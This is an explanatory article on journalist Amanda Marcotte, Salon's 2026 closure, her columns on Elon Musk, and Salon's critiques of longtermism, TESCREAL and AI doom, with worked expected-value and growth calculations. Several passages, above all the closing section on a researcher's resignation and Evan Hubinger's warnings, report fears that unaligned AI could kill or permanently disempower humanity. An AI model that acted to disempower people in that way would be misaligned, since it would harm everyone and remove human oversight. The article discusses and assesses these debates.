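# Amanda Marcotte, Salon and the critique of Elon Musk, longtermism and AI doom

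## Who Amanda Marcotte is, and the ideas in dispute

Amanda Marcotte is an American journalist who writes about politics and feminism from a liberal point of view. She was senior politics writer at Salon, a progressive online magazine, until it closed on 5 November 2026, and her columns there often criticized Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. Salon also published some of the best-known attacks on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Émile P. Torres wrote them. In 2026 another Salon writer, Troy Farah, wrote about AI doom, which is critics' and journalists' shorthand for the claim that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Because all this appeared on one site, it is easy to mistake Torres's or Farah's arguments for Marcotte's.

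### Marcotte's career

Marcotte began writing for Pandagon, a liberal blog, around 2004. In January 2007 John Edwards, a former senator then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, hired her to run his campaign's blog. Conservatives searched her old posts and found, among other things, vulgar jokes about the virgin birth of Jesus. Bill Donohue, the president of the Catholic League, led calls for Edwards to fire her. Edwards said that some of the remarks had personally offended him but that her job was safe. She resigned about two weeks after she was hired. A few days later, in an article for Salon, she blamed a "right-wing smear machine".

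She went on to write for Slate and the Guardian, and then full-time for Salon. Her Salon author page, *Amanda Marcotte*, also lists Rolling Stone, USA Today and the Los Angeles Times as outlets, along with a first place in the 2024 National Arts and Entertainment Journalism awards. In June 2025, Salon turned her newsletter, "Standing Room Only", into a weekly YouTube show and podcast (Salon, 2025). Partner sites such as Alternet reprinted many of her columns, so the same piece often appears at more than one web address.

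Of Marcotte's three books, *Troll Nation* (2018) best shows how she reads the right. In it, she argues that American conservatism had been heading towards someone like Donald Trump for years, and that he did not hijack it. By her account, right-wing media had largely stopped arguing for small government or family values and instead stoked resentment among white traditionalists who felt they had lost control of the culture. In her view, the result is a politics of trolling that puts upsetting liberals ahead of policy.

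This is a theory of motive. It can explain why voters stay loyal to a politician whose programme does little for them, which is hard to explain by taking the programme at face value. Such theories usually have a weakness, though, because a writer who has decided that an argument is a pretext has little reason to check whether it is any good. That matters for longtermism because longtermists offer an explicit, partly numerical argument, and their motives don't determine whether it is right.

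Salon (2026) announced its closure in *Goodbye from Salon*, a short farewell with no named author. Lindsay (2026), in *Salon, Pioneering Digital News Website, Shutters After 31 Years*, dates the site's launch to 20 November 1995, so it closed about two weeks before its thirty-first anniversary. Salon wrote that its publishing model was "no longer sustainable", in a passage of the farewell reproduced in Slashdot's *Salon, One of the Web's Pioneering News Outlets, Shuts Down* (2026). That model combined advertising with paid subscriptions, according to Imbornone (2026), in *So Long, Salon. We’ll Miss You*. The last owner, a cryptocurrency marketing company called Find.co, bought the site in November 2023 from two entrepreneurs who had paid $5 million for it four years earlier.

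The closure affected 19 full-time employees and a handful of contractors, according to the Associated Press, as quoted by Slashdot. The archive, including Marcotte's columns and Torres's articles, may stay online for a while. Raw Story's *Right-wing frenzy as legendary progressive outlet folds* (2026) reports that Salon told the Associated Press it had no immediate plans to take the archive down.

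On Patreon, a site where readers pay writers directly, Marcotte has since given a blunter explanation than her employer's. She wrote that she and "everyone" were "the latest victim of AI's predations". Slashdot quotes the phrase without her reasoning. Publishers commonly complain that AI-written search summaries answer readers' questions before they click through to an article, and Marcotte may have had that in mind. If so, her complaint is about current jobs and traffic, which is very different from the fear that AI will end humanity.

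### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good with money and careers. It took shape around 2010, largely among Oxford philosophers such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and much of its early advice concerned global poverty. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to the movement, estimates that its top charities save a life for several thousand dollars, for instance by handing out mosquito nets to prevent malaria. Effective altruists habitually compare ways of doing good. If one charity saves ten times as many lives per dollar as another, they will say the money should go to it, no matter how moving the other charity's appeal is.

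Longtermism grew within the movement when some of its members extended the comparison to people not yet born. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) makes the moderate case that improving the long-run future is *a* key priority, because future people matter morally, there could be a great many of them, and people alive today can make their lives go better or worse. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, argues for the stronger view that in the most important decisions people face today, effects on the far future matter most, and the best options are those with the best far-future effects. Someone who accepts the moderate view can still give mainly to malaria charities, but the stronger view, which alarms critics most, makes that much harder.

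An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The second category includes outcomes that people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that never ends. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total existential risk over the following hundred years at about one in six. He put the risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million, and the risk from AI not aligned with human aims at one in ten, the largest of any single source. These figures are Ord's own considered guesses, which he presents as rough. They help explain why people who began with malaria nets ended up talking about AI.

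### Why extinction weighs so much

The best-known version of the arithmetic is in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in the journal Global Policy in 2013. Bostrom first calculates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would add up to 10^18 years of life (a one followed by eighteen zeros), or 10^16 lives of a century each. He then supposes that people settle other planets throughout the region of space that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach, given the universe's accelerating expansion, and that one star in a thousand there has a planet fit for a billion people for a billion years. That gives 10^34 years of human life, which is 10^16 times the total for Earth alone.

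Bostrom calls this a lower bound, and the phrase can mislead. It is a floor on how much human life there could be if people did spread through the reachable universe. It says nothing about how likely they are to do so. (A further estimate in the paper, which allows for minds running on computers, comes to 10^54 life-years.)

Now suppose that some project lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion, say from 10 per cent to 9.9999999 per cent. The expected gain is the size of the prize multiplied by the change in probability:

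10^34 life-years × 10^-9 = 10^25 life-years

At a hundred years per life, that is 10^23 lives. A billion dollars spent on malaria nets, at $5,000 per life saved, would save 200,000 people. If the extinction project also cost a billion dollars, it would do about half a billion billion times as much good. Scepticism about space settlement does not change the conclusion much. Even if humanity has only one chance in a trillion of ever reaching Bostrom's figure, the project is still worth 10^13 life-years, or a hundred billion lives, about twelve times the number of people now alive.

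The usual objection to this calculation is that if a large enough payoff can make up for any probability, however small, then the most speculative project will always beat the most certain good. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Bostrom himself wrote a standard illustration of it, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger raises the reward until it outweighs the doubt, and Pascal hands over the wallet because he always follows expected value.

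The one-in-a-billion figure is open to the same suspicion, because nobody has measured it. No experiment could distinguish a project that cuts extinction risk by one in a billion from a project that cuts it by one in a billion billion or slightly raises it. If the project raises the risk, the same multiplication gives an equally enormous harm.

Longtermists mostly reply that the real probabilities are much larger. If Ord's estimate of one in six is even roughly right, the risk of catastrophe this century is high enough to object to without any exotic mathematics. This seems right for humanity as a whole, but it is weaker as advice to a donor, because the chance that a catastrophe happens is different from the chance that one grant prevents it. Greaves and MacAskill themselves treat fanaticism as a serious problem for their case.

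A second reply is that ignoring tiny probabilities creates problems of its own, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Suppose someone is certain to receive some good, and can swap it for a vastly larger one that is very slightly less likely. That looks like a good trade, and so does each similar trade after it. After enough of them, the person holds a minute chance of something immense, which is the kind of gamble the mugger offers Pascal. To avoid this result, one must either deny that a chain of improvements is itself an improvement or refuse, at some point, to accept a slightly lower probability in return for any gain, however large. So the mugging gives good reason to distrust expected value at the extremes, but nobody has a comfortable rule to replace it.

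David Thorstad, a philosopher and persistent critic of these sums, disputes the 10^34 figure instead. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad points out that if humanity survives this century, it still faces the dangers of the next. If the risk is one in six in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about five more. If ten billion people are alive throughout each century, the same one-in-a-billion cut in this century's risk is worth about 6,000 life-years, or 75 lifetimes of eighty years, where the original sum gave 10^25 life-years. The usual answer is that the present is uniquely dangerous and that risk will fall to almost nothing once humanity learns to handle its technology. That may be true, but it is a substantial prediction about the next few centuries, and the astronomical figures depend on it far more than is apparent from the simple multiplication.

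Other critics accept the probabilities but deny that people who would never be born count. On this view, someone who never exists loses nothing. Extinction would still be terrible because it would kill about eight billion people, but the 10^34 figure would be irrelevant. Longtermists answer that if merely possible people count for nothing, it is hard to explain why it is wrong to knowingly create a child whose life would be nothing but pain. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about this and still do.

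A person can therefore take AI doom seriously without being a longtermist. A one per cent chance that AI kills everyone now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is reason enough for alarm without counting future people on distant planets. So an attack on longtermism leaves much of the worry about AI unanswered.

### TESCREAL and pronatalism

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they treat as one bundle. Transhumanists want to use technology to take human bodies and minds beyond their natural limits. Extropianism was an optimistic, mostly libertarian branch of transhumanism that flourished in the 1990s. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to improve itself so fast that it transforms the world, and modern cosmists want minds of human origin to spread through the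 universe. Rationalism here means the online community around the website LessWrong, which tries to reason better and has long worried about AI. Effective altruism and longtermism supply the last three letters. TESCREAL is a critics' term, and few of the people it covers apply it to themselves.

Pronatalism, the view that people should have more children, is not among the seven. Its supporters usually argue from falling birth rates. Pronatalists and longtermists both look forward to large numbers of future people, but Bostrom's calculation gives pronatalism little support. His figure of 10^34 depends on how long humanity lasts and how far it spreads, and this century's birth rate hardly affects it unless falling birth rates threaten human survival. Musk thinks they do, and has called them a bigger danger to civilisation than global warming.

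## Marcotte on Musk: Twitter, government and birth rates

In her Salon columns, Marcotte treats Musk mostly as a powerful man who badly wants approval. Four columns from December 2022 to April 2025 illustrate her method. One is about free speech on Twitter, and another is about Musk's time in the Trump administration. The other two, on women and on his children, cover subjects related to his warnings about birth rates but don't directly address those warnings. She is good at catching Musk in contradictions but less reliable on his reasons, which she usually supplies herself.

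### Free speech on Twitter

Musk gave free speech as his reason for buying Twitter. In a press release quoted in Pirate Wires' *Elon takes Twitter* (2022), he called it "the bedrock of a functioning democracy" and described Twitter as the digital town square. *When Elon Musk owns speech, it isn't free* (Rupar and Berlatsky, 2022) records that he was still giving that reason when the $44 billion deal closed in October. On 15 December, Twitter suspended several journalists who had been covering him.

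Marcotte (2022) responded four days later in *Elon Musk's censorship spree*. Her evidence of hypocrisy is solid. Musk had polled Twitter users on whether to reinstate the journalists, disliked the answer, held a second poll and lost that too. He let most of them back, then banned the Washington Post's Taylor Lorenz and reversed that ban as well. But Marcotte thinks hypocrisy is only part of the explanation. She argues that conservatives are the ones who fear being persuaded, though they imagine that liberals suppress right-wing ideas because those ideas are secretly irresistible. She cites book bans in schools and Musk's vow to defeat the "woke mind virus".

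Marcotte leaves out Musk's explanation, which was that the journalists had endangered his family by sharing his whereabouts in real time. Most of them had reported on, or linked to, an account that tracked his private jet using public flight data. This was a poor excuse, because Twitter had introduced its rule against sharing live locations only the day before, and in November Musk had cited his tolerance of that account as proof of his commitment to free speech. Marcotte could have strengthened her charge of hypocrisy by quoting him.

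Her account of the far-right figures whom Musk let back on is less convincing. She writes that Twitter had banned them for harassment or lies, or in Trump's case for inciting violence, and never for reasoned debate. A report from Montclair State University, *Post Amnesty Twitter Outlook and Spike in Grooming Term* (2022), gives similar reasons for the suspensions that Musk's November amnesty covered, but it also includes hate speech. A rule against hate speech can prohibit opinions as well as threats. Twitter had locked out the Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site, over a joke that called a transgender official "man of the year", and it suspended the psychologist Jordan Peterson over a post about a transgender actor. Musk restored both accounts. Even if both posts were cruel, Twitter was punishing a view about gender that many Americans hold.

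Marcotte also says that Musk let neo-Nazis back because he thought their ideas deserved a hearing. She doesn't quote him saying so, and at the time he justified the decision by citing another poll, in which users voted for a general amnesty.

Some writers doubted from the start that the Twitter purchase was a right-wing project. Young (2022), in *Elon Musk Is Not the Enemy*, complained in May that commentators were treating it as one. She thought the debate reflected badly on both left and right, although she also expected Musk's reforms to fail. Musk's later conduct fits Marcotte's reading better than Young's. He endorsed Trump in July 2024 and spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars helping him win. That doesn't show what he wanted in 2022, since his politics seem to have changed a good deal.

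### Musk in government

After the election Trump put Musk in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, a cost-cutting office that dismissed large numbers of federal workers and cancelled grants and contracts. Protesters picketed Tesla showrooms in response. In *Efforts to turn Musk into a MAGA martyr are backfiring*, Marcotte (2025) argued on 20 March that Republicans were trying to present Musk as a victim and failing, because he was too rich and self-pitying to attract sympathy. She thought he was damaging Trump's standing as well as his own.

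Parts of that are testable, and she was partly right. She cited Tesla's falling share price, a slump in the resale value of its cars and Republican congressmen jeered at town halls. Within two weeks, Tesla reported first-quarter deliveries 13 per cent lower than a year before, and the candidate Musk backed for Wisconsin's Supreme Court lost by about ten points, though Musk and groups tied to him had spent some $20 million on the race. The share price was weaker evidence, since it roughly doubled by the end of the year. She cited no poll to show Musk's effect on Trump's approval ratings. She did quote commenters on a Reddit forum for fans of the podcaster Joe Rogan. They are not Musk's usual critics, but nobody knows how many of Rogan's listeners share their views.

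In his defence, Musk told Sean Hannity on Fox News that he had never done anything harmful and that Democrats were burning cars and shooting at dealerships. Marcotte replies that Democratic leaders had neither committed nor encouraged such attacks, and that most of the protests were legal and peaceful. She concedes some vandalism and a handful of fires, but quotes his line about bullets only as part of a false accusation against Democrats. Musk was wrong about who was responsible, but someone had shot at a Tesla dealership in Oregon twice that month.

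She then quotes his remark that empathy is the "fundamental weakness of Western civilization" and says he was sneering at sympathy for pensioners, AIDS patients and sacked civil servants. Musk did say this on Rogan's podcast, but he was talking largely about immigration. In the same conversation he said that he believed in empathy and that people should care about one another, but complained that others exploit empathy. This is a different claim from the one in the column, though a reader may find it no more attractive.

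In an aside that bears more directly on longtermism, Marcotte writes, without giving a source, that Musk often speaks of how he would like to replace humanity with robots and AI programs. Musk has predicted that machines will outthink people and that robots will outnumber them, but he has also warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity. Marcotte presents as a wish something he has predicted and at times feared. Such a wish would also be hard to reconcile with his alarm about birth rates, since someone who wanted machines to replace people would have little reason to worry about too few births.

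Musk said DOGE was needed because the United States would go bankrupt without deep cuts. He had talked of saving as much as $2 trillion, but federal spending rose that year. Sullivan (2026), in *My Musk Problem And Ours*, gives Musk full credit for his rockets but judges that DOGE saved almost nothing and blames him for the deaths of thousands of children whose HIV treatment the cuts disrupted. The number of deaths is hard to establish because it depends on estimating what would have happened had the aid continued. Marcotte gives only one sarcastic sentence to whether the cuts saved money and whom they hurt, though these are still better questions about DOGE than whether Musk is likeable.

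AlterNet's digest of the column, *'MAGA martyr'*, repeats the insults and the line about empathy but omits the material on Tesla's sales and share price, so its readers got even less of the evidence.

Musk left the administration at the end of May 2025 and has grown richer since. The Salon column of 20 June 2026 about the "trillionaire class" is by Chauncey DeVega, not Marcotte. DeVega puts Musk's fortune at more than $1.3 trillion after SpaceX's stock-market listing, and argues that the principle of one person, one vote never allowed for wealth on that scale. This argument about power would hold even if Musk's motives were excellent, and the sums spent on elections are large enough to support it. *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026) reports that by July billionaires had put $433 million into the 2026 midterms, 80 per cent of it for Republicans. By October, Sullivan put Musk's own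 spending at $366 million, the most any individual had ever spent on an American election.

### Taylor Swift and the "legion"

In September 2024 the singer Taylor Swift endorsed Kamala Harris for president and signed the post "Childless Cat Lady", an insult JD Vance, then Trump's running mate, had used against women without children. Musk replied that she had won and that he would give her a child and "guard your cats with my life".

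In *Taylor Swift's "Childless Cat Lady" endorsement of Kamala Harris*, published on 12 September, Marcotte (2024) argues that men like Musk and Vance are angry because women have stopped caring what they think. As evidence that women have changed, she cites later marriage and motherhood, a narrower pay gap and cultural quarrels from the 2010s, such as the one over "vocal fry", a low, creaky way of speaking for which men scolded young women. She calls Musk's post sexual harassment and jokes, without offering evidence, that he bought Twitter just so that people would have to look at his tweets.

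Musk's meaning is a little uncertain. A Salon news story, *I'll guard your cats with my life* (2024), described the post as an offer to impregnate Swift, but Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Offer to Give Taylor Swift a Child* noted that he might have been offering one of the children he already had. He was presumably joking either way, but a joke about giving a stranger a baby in return for her political opinion is still demeaning.

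Nine months before Musk's post, Marcotte (2023) had drawn much the same lesson from the reaction to Swift's appearance on the cover of Time, in a column that was not about him. His post was a vivid new example of something she already believed. She may still be right, but one more example adds little evidence for a theory about millions of men.

Marcotte wrote most fully about Musk as a father seven months later, in Salon's *Elon Musk’s baby mama drama matters* (2025), published on 21 April. She was responding to a Wall Street Journal report from that month on how Musk dealt with the mothers of his children. Axios' *The push for women to have more children has a powerful ally* (2025) set the same report beside the Trump administration's efforts to raise the birth rate. Marcotte recounts the Journal's findings that Musk approached women online about having his children, offered them money,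 wanted surrogates so that he could have a "legion" of children, and planned a compound in Texas for the mothers. She concludes that the Christian right stayed quiet because it had always cared about male dominance and never about family values. She extends the argument to online influencers who tell men to be domineering, and says that men who follow the advice will end up alone.

Marcotte relies entirely on the Journal for the facts about Musk. He responded publicly by posting that the gossip site TMZ was a better publication, without denying the Journal's account. She infers that he is lonely from the fact that few of the mothers seemed to want the compound and that he dealt with them through lawyers. This is a reasonable guess, but she has not interviewed him. Her evidence for the wider claim that masculinity influencers make men lonely is a few notorious figures and one journalist's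 year of dating conservatives. It may instead be that lonely men seek out such influencers.

Marcotte leaves out the reason Musk gives for having so many children. In a 2022 post quoted in RealClearBooks' *The Loneliness of the Conservative Pronatalist* (2025), he said he was doing his best "to help the underpopulation crisis". The Journal reported that he told one of the mothers they would need surrogates to reach "legion-level before the apocalypse", but Marcotte repeats only the part about a legion.

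There are good grounds to doubt this reason. Prospect's *Elon Musk’s IVF obsession* (2025) counts 14 known children, about as many as are born worldwide every three or four seconds. That is too few to affect falling birth rates, so it is fair to look for another motive. But Musk's foundation also gave $10 million to population research at the University of Texas, which does little to raise his standing among men online. He may want both a dynasty and a larger human population.

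Other critics think the motive is racial. We Hunted the Mammoth's *Liz Bruenig and the white baby men* (2025) argues that the men who dominate pronatalism mostly want more white babies. The evidence about Musk himself is ambiguous. In April 2024 he replied to a video promoting the Great Replacement, a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white populations with immigrants. In the post, quoted by Althouse (2024), he wrote that the theory "fails to address the foundational issue of low birth rates". He moved the subject from immigrants to births but didn't say the theory was false. Marcotte attacks racism elsewhere, including in the Twitter column, but in the columns on Swift and the "legion" she criticizes men's wish to control women.

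### The argument she does not answer

"Low birth rates will end civilization," Musk wrote in a post quoted in NPR's *As birthrates tumble, some progressives say the left needs to offer ideas* (2026). MacAskill makes a more careful case in *What We Owe the Future*, a book that Musk has recommended. He argues that fewer people would mean fewer researchers, which would lead to technological stagnation and so a higher chance of extinction or collapse.

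The part about researchers depends on a finding from economics that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For a long time the world kept progress going by adding researchers, partly because the population was growing and more people went to university. But the share of people who do research cannot rise forever. Once it stops rising, a shrinking population means fewer researchers working on increasingly hard problems.

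The economist Charles Jones worked out what follows in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In a simplified version of his model, A is the level of technology and R the number of researchers, both set to 1 today:

growth rate of A = 1% × R ÷ A³

The A³ is there because ideas get harder to find, and the power of three is close to what Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole American economy. If R stays at 1, technology keeps improving for ever, though more and more slowly, and after a thousand years it is about three times as advanced as today. If R falls by 1 per cent a year, A never gets above 1.59, so technology never becomes more than 59 per cent better than it is now, however long people survive. Most of that gain comes in the first century.

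Birth rates like those in the United States today could produce a fall of that size. American women now have 1.6 children each on average, according to NPR, while a population needs about 2.1 to stay steady. If the whole world settled at 1.6, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the one before, a decline of roughly 0.9 per cent a year.

In the last step of his argument, MacAskill says humanity could get stuck at a level of technology advanced enough to make engineered pandemics but not to defend against them. Even a small yearly risk would then add up. At one in a thousand a year, the chance of getting through a thousand years is about 37 per cent. This is the weakest step, because further progress might create new weapons faster than new defences, and a slowdown that came before the worst weapons would be a good thing. Thorstad's objection to the astronomical figures also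 applies here, since the argument assumes there is a safe level of technology somewhere ahead and nobody knows whether there is.

MacAskill also writes that AI could solve this problem by doing research. If machines can replace scientists, the number of human births no longer limits the number of ideas. That possibility was speculative when the book came out in 2022 but is much less so now, and it weakens the argument more than anything in Marcotte's columns does.

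### What the population figures support

World fertility fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.3 in 2021, according to World Bank figures in Fortune (2024). The UN projected in 2024 that the population would rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, forecast in 2020 an earlier and lower peak of 9.7 billion in 2064, with a fall to 8.8 billion by 2100. Both forecasts show a larger population in 2100 than today.

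So Musk is wrong if he means that a worldwide collapse is under way, and Karpf, in *Pronatalism*, is right that for now world population growth is only slowing. But the outlook is different for some countries, such as China, which the UN expects to shrink from 1.4 billion people to a little over 600 million by 2100. An Atlantic essay quoted by We Hunted the Mammoth says only six countries will have fertility above replacement by then, which matches the Seattle institute's more recent work.

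Musk has also said that without enough births "people will disappear", a line New Statesman (2024) quotes from an appearance in Italy. Any population that stays below replacement for ever will eventually die out, but at 1.6 children per woman it would take around 2,500 years for 8 billion people to do so. Demographers can't predict fertility that far ahead, and in the 1960s the mainstream fear was overpopulation. MacAskill's argument doesn't require extinction through low birth rates, but it does require fertility to stay low for a century or more. In the meantime, the number of researchers could keep rising for decades as poorer countries send more people to university.

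Marcotte engages with none of this, though her own evidence is closer to it than she seems to notice. She lists later motherhood as a sign of women's liberation, and pronatalists list it as a cause of falling birth rates. If both are right, someone who welcomes the liberation needs either an argument that a shrinking population is nothing to fear or a way to raise birth rates that leaves women free. Current Affairs' *There are many threats to humanity* makes the first argument. In Carolina Population Center's *Most people in the U.S. want kids but lack societal support*, the demographer Karen Guzzo says that most Americans want children but lack the support to raise them as they would like. If she is right, governments could take the second course and raise the birth rate somewhat by helping people have the children they already want, though countries that have spent heavily on this have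 mostly seen modest results.

Marcotte's complaint about control fits some pronatalists. Before he became vice president, Vance proposed taxing childlessness and giving parents extra votes on behalf of their children, according to Reason (2025). The complaint doesn't fit MacAskill, who thinks having children can be a good thing to do but rejects scolding people who have none and opposes restricting contraception or abortion.

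## Longtermism and AI doom as ideologies of the powerful

No column by Marcotte on Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism, longtermism, AI hype or AI doom has been found, though she wrote so much for Salon that one may exist. Torres and Farah, who wrote about these subjects for Salon, argue that rich men in technology believe such ideas, fund them or profit from them. Much of that is true of particular men, but it doesn't show whether the ideas are correct.

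### Bankman-Fried and the collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and said he was getting rich to give the money away. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to spend at least $100 million that year, mostly on longtermist causes. Nick Beckstead, co-author of the paper on tiny probabilities, ran the fund, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. In November FTX went bankrupt with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing because Bankman-Fried had let his own trading firm use it. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

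Torres blamed longtermism in Salon that same month. The best evidence for a connection is an answer Bankman-Fried gave before the collapse, when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried, who controlled other people's savings, said, with some caveats, that he would take the bet and keep playing double or nothing. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02, so it reaches about 1.22 after ten rounds, but the chance that anything is left by then is 0.51^10, or about one in 840. Greaves and MacAskill worry about this kind of fanaticism.

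Still, many people commit fraud without any philosophy. Days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told Kelsey Piper of Vox that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, but later said he had meant corporate public relations, not his giving. If the ethics were a front, longtermism did not cause the fraud, though it gave him a good reputation to hide behind. MacAskill responded that anyone who had deceived customers and misused their money had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. That describes the principles fairly, but it doesn't explain why so many people who held them trusted him.

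### Torres's articles

Torres was attacking longtermism well before FTX collapsed. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) discusses a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of work on existential risk, that played down climate change as an existential risk. Torres grants that billionaires may dismiss the threat because they expect to sit out a disaster in their bunkers, but thinks the deeper reason is longtermism. If humanity's potential over billions of years matters most, a catastrophe that kills a billion people hardly counts as long as civilisation recovers.

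Torres applied this to Musk in a July 2022 Salon article, arguing that a single view of the future lies behind SpaceX, the brain-implant company Neuralink, Musk's alarm about birth rates and his attempt to buy Twitter, which seemed at the time to have failed. Torres adds that because Musk is so rich, everyone may well end up with the future he wants.

There is evidence that Musk likes these ideas. He had shared Bostrom's 2003 paper on what is lost by delaying space settlement, and in August 2022 he called MacAskill's book a close match for his philosophy. It is harder to show that these ideas motivate him. He founded SpaceX in 2002, some fifteen years before anyone used the word "longtermism", and the idea may have given him a justification for what he already wanted to do. *Muskian Futurism* (Ranger and Ranger, 2025) finds several overlapping strands in his politics, including cyber-libertarianism,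 white supremacism and self-interest. That seems more accurate than attributing his politics to a single doctrine.

*Understanding "longtermism"* (2022), which Salon ran that August, is about the philosophy itself. Torres says Bostrom first defined existential risk as anything that would prevent a posthuman civilisation, then widened it to include anything that would stop people from colonising space and running vast numbers of simulated people on computers. By those definitions, if people chose to stay as they are and lived contentedly on Earth for as long as it lasts, that would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt.

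Bostrom's formal definition in 2002 was closer to the usual one and did not mention posthumans. But he then classified survivable disasters by how they would prevent or spoil a posthuman future, so Torres reads him correctly. The reading fits Ord less well, because Ord leaves later generations to decide what humanity's potential is.

In September Torres followed with "Selling 'longtermism'", which argues that the movement used public relations to make a radical doctrine look moderate. MacAskill did defend the moderate view in a bestseller and the strong one in an academic paper, and most readers read only the bestseller. But he published both under his own name, and the paper was free online, so he was marketing the doctrine in an ordinary way rather than concealing it.

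Others also linked longtermism to billionaires. A mocking column in The Intercept (2022) described it as "beloved by Elon Musk and Peter Thiel", though the writer admitted to having read two articles and almost a dozen tweets about it. Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, turned out to be a bad example. Torres later told Menhard, in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, that longtermism was central to the thinking of Musk and Tallinn. Tallinn is the better example, since he has spent years and a good deal of money on existential risk.

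### The TESCREAL argument and its critics

Gebru and Torres gave the critique its fullest form in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do more or less any intellectual work. They first argue, on engineering grounds, that such a system can't be tested for safety the way a program that reads X-rays can. The X-ray program has a defined purpose to test it against, but nobody can list everything that people will do with a general system.

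Gebru and Torres use history to explain why companies want AGI anyway. Early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Later transhumanists mostly rejected state coercion and relied on technology and individual choice, but Gebru and Torres think they kept the eugenicists' aim of producing superior beings. Extropianism grew out of transhumanism, and its mailing list brought together people who later shaped rationalism and longtermism, including Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong.

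Thiel, Musk and Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, Musk and Thiel were among OpenAI's first backers, and Tallinn and Bankman-Fried put large sums into Anthropic. Gebru and Torres conclude that the people building AGI have inherited the eugenicists' prejudices as well as their ambitions, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They argue that talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps the companies escape accountability, and they want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

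The funding is well documented, and it shows that a small circle had great influence over who built AI. The argument from eugenics is weaker, since the eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson also developed correlation and regression, which social scientists still use. Gebru and Torres reply that the old attitudes persist, and they can point to a racist email that Bostrom sent to the extropians' list in the 1990s, for which he apologised in 2023. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, also finds race science in the history of the rationalist community. This evidence is good reason to scrutinise those people, but it has no bearing on whether an AI system would obey its makers.

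Effective altruists who have answered Torres object mainly to grouping these ideologies under one label, TESCREAL. They say that extropianism and cosmism are nearly the same thing, and that someone who pays for malaria nets may have no interest in living forever. They also point out that people under the label disagree about the most important question. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI, while Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whom Torres also includes, wants it built as fast as possible.

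Torres answers that these are two branches of one family. Both expect superhuman AI to bring either paradise or ruin and differ mainly over which is more likely. This has some merit as intellectual history. But the label covers both people who want to ban a technology and people who want to race ahead with it, so it is little help in predicting what anyone will do. Gebru and Torres themselves conclude that companies should not be trying to build AGI, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Andreessen's.

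Like this critique, Marcotte's columns on Musk treat his stated concern for humanity as cover for something uglier. But Torres studies what Musk reads and takes him to be a believer, while Marcotte thinks he wants attention and control over women. Torres thinks Musk went after Twitter to steer civilisation, not to win an audience. Torres also makes eugenics and race central, which Marcotte's columns on Musk do not. Torres has one clear advantage in having read the arguments and tried to answer them.

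### Farah and Doctorow on AI doom

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 100 million views, and noted that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. In posts quoted by the computer scientist Cal Newport, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

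Farah responded eight days after the resignation in Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?*, an essay that places AI in a long line of human fantasies about extinction. Farah says nobody knows whether AI will cause mass destruction, and thinks the heads of AI companies make matters worse by warning that it might. Farah is right that nobody knows, but not knowing whether a product will kill a large part of humanity is usually a reason to keep it off the market.

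Farah also interviewed the novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow for Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*. Doctorow attributes AI hype to companies' need to keep their share prices high. In his account, investors pay more for shares in a growing company because they are buying a claim on its future earnings, and the company can use those expensive shares to buy other firms and pay its executives. Once it has saturated its market, it needs a new story about growth or the share price collapses. The current story is that AI will give employers a workplace without workers, and Doctorow says the resulting bubble doubled in a year, from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion.

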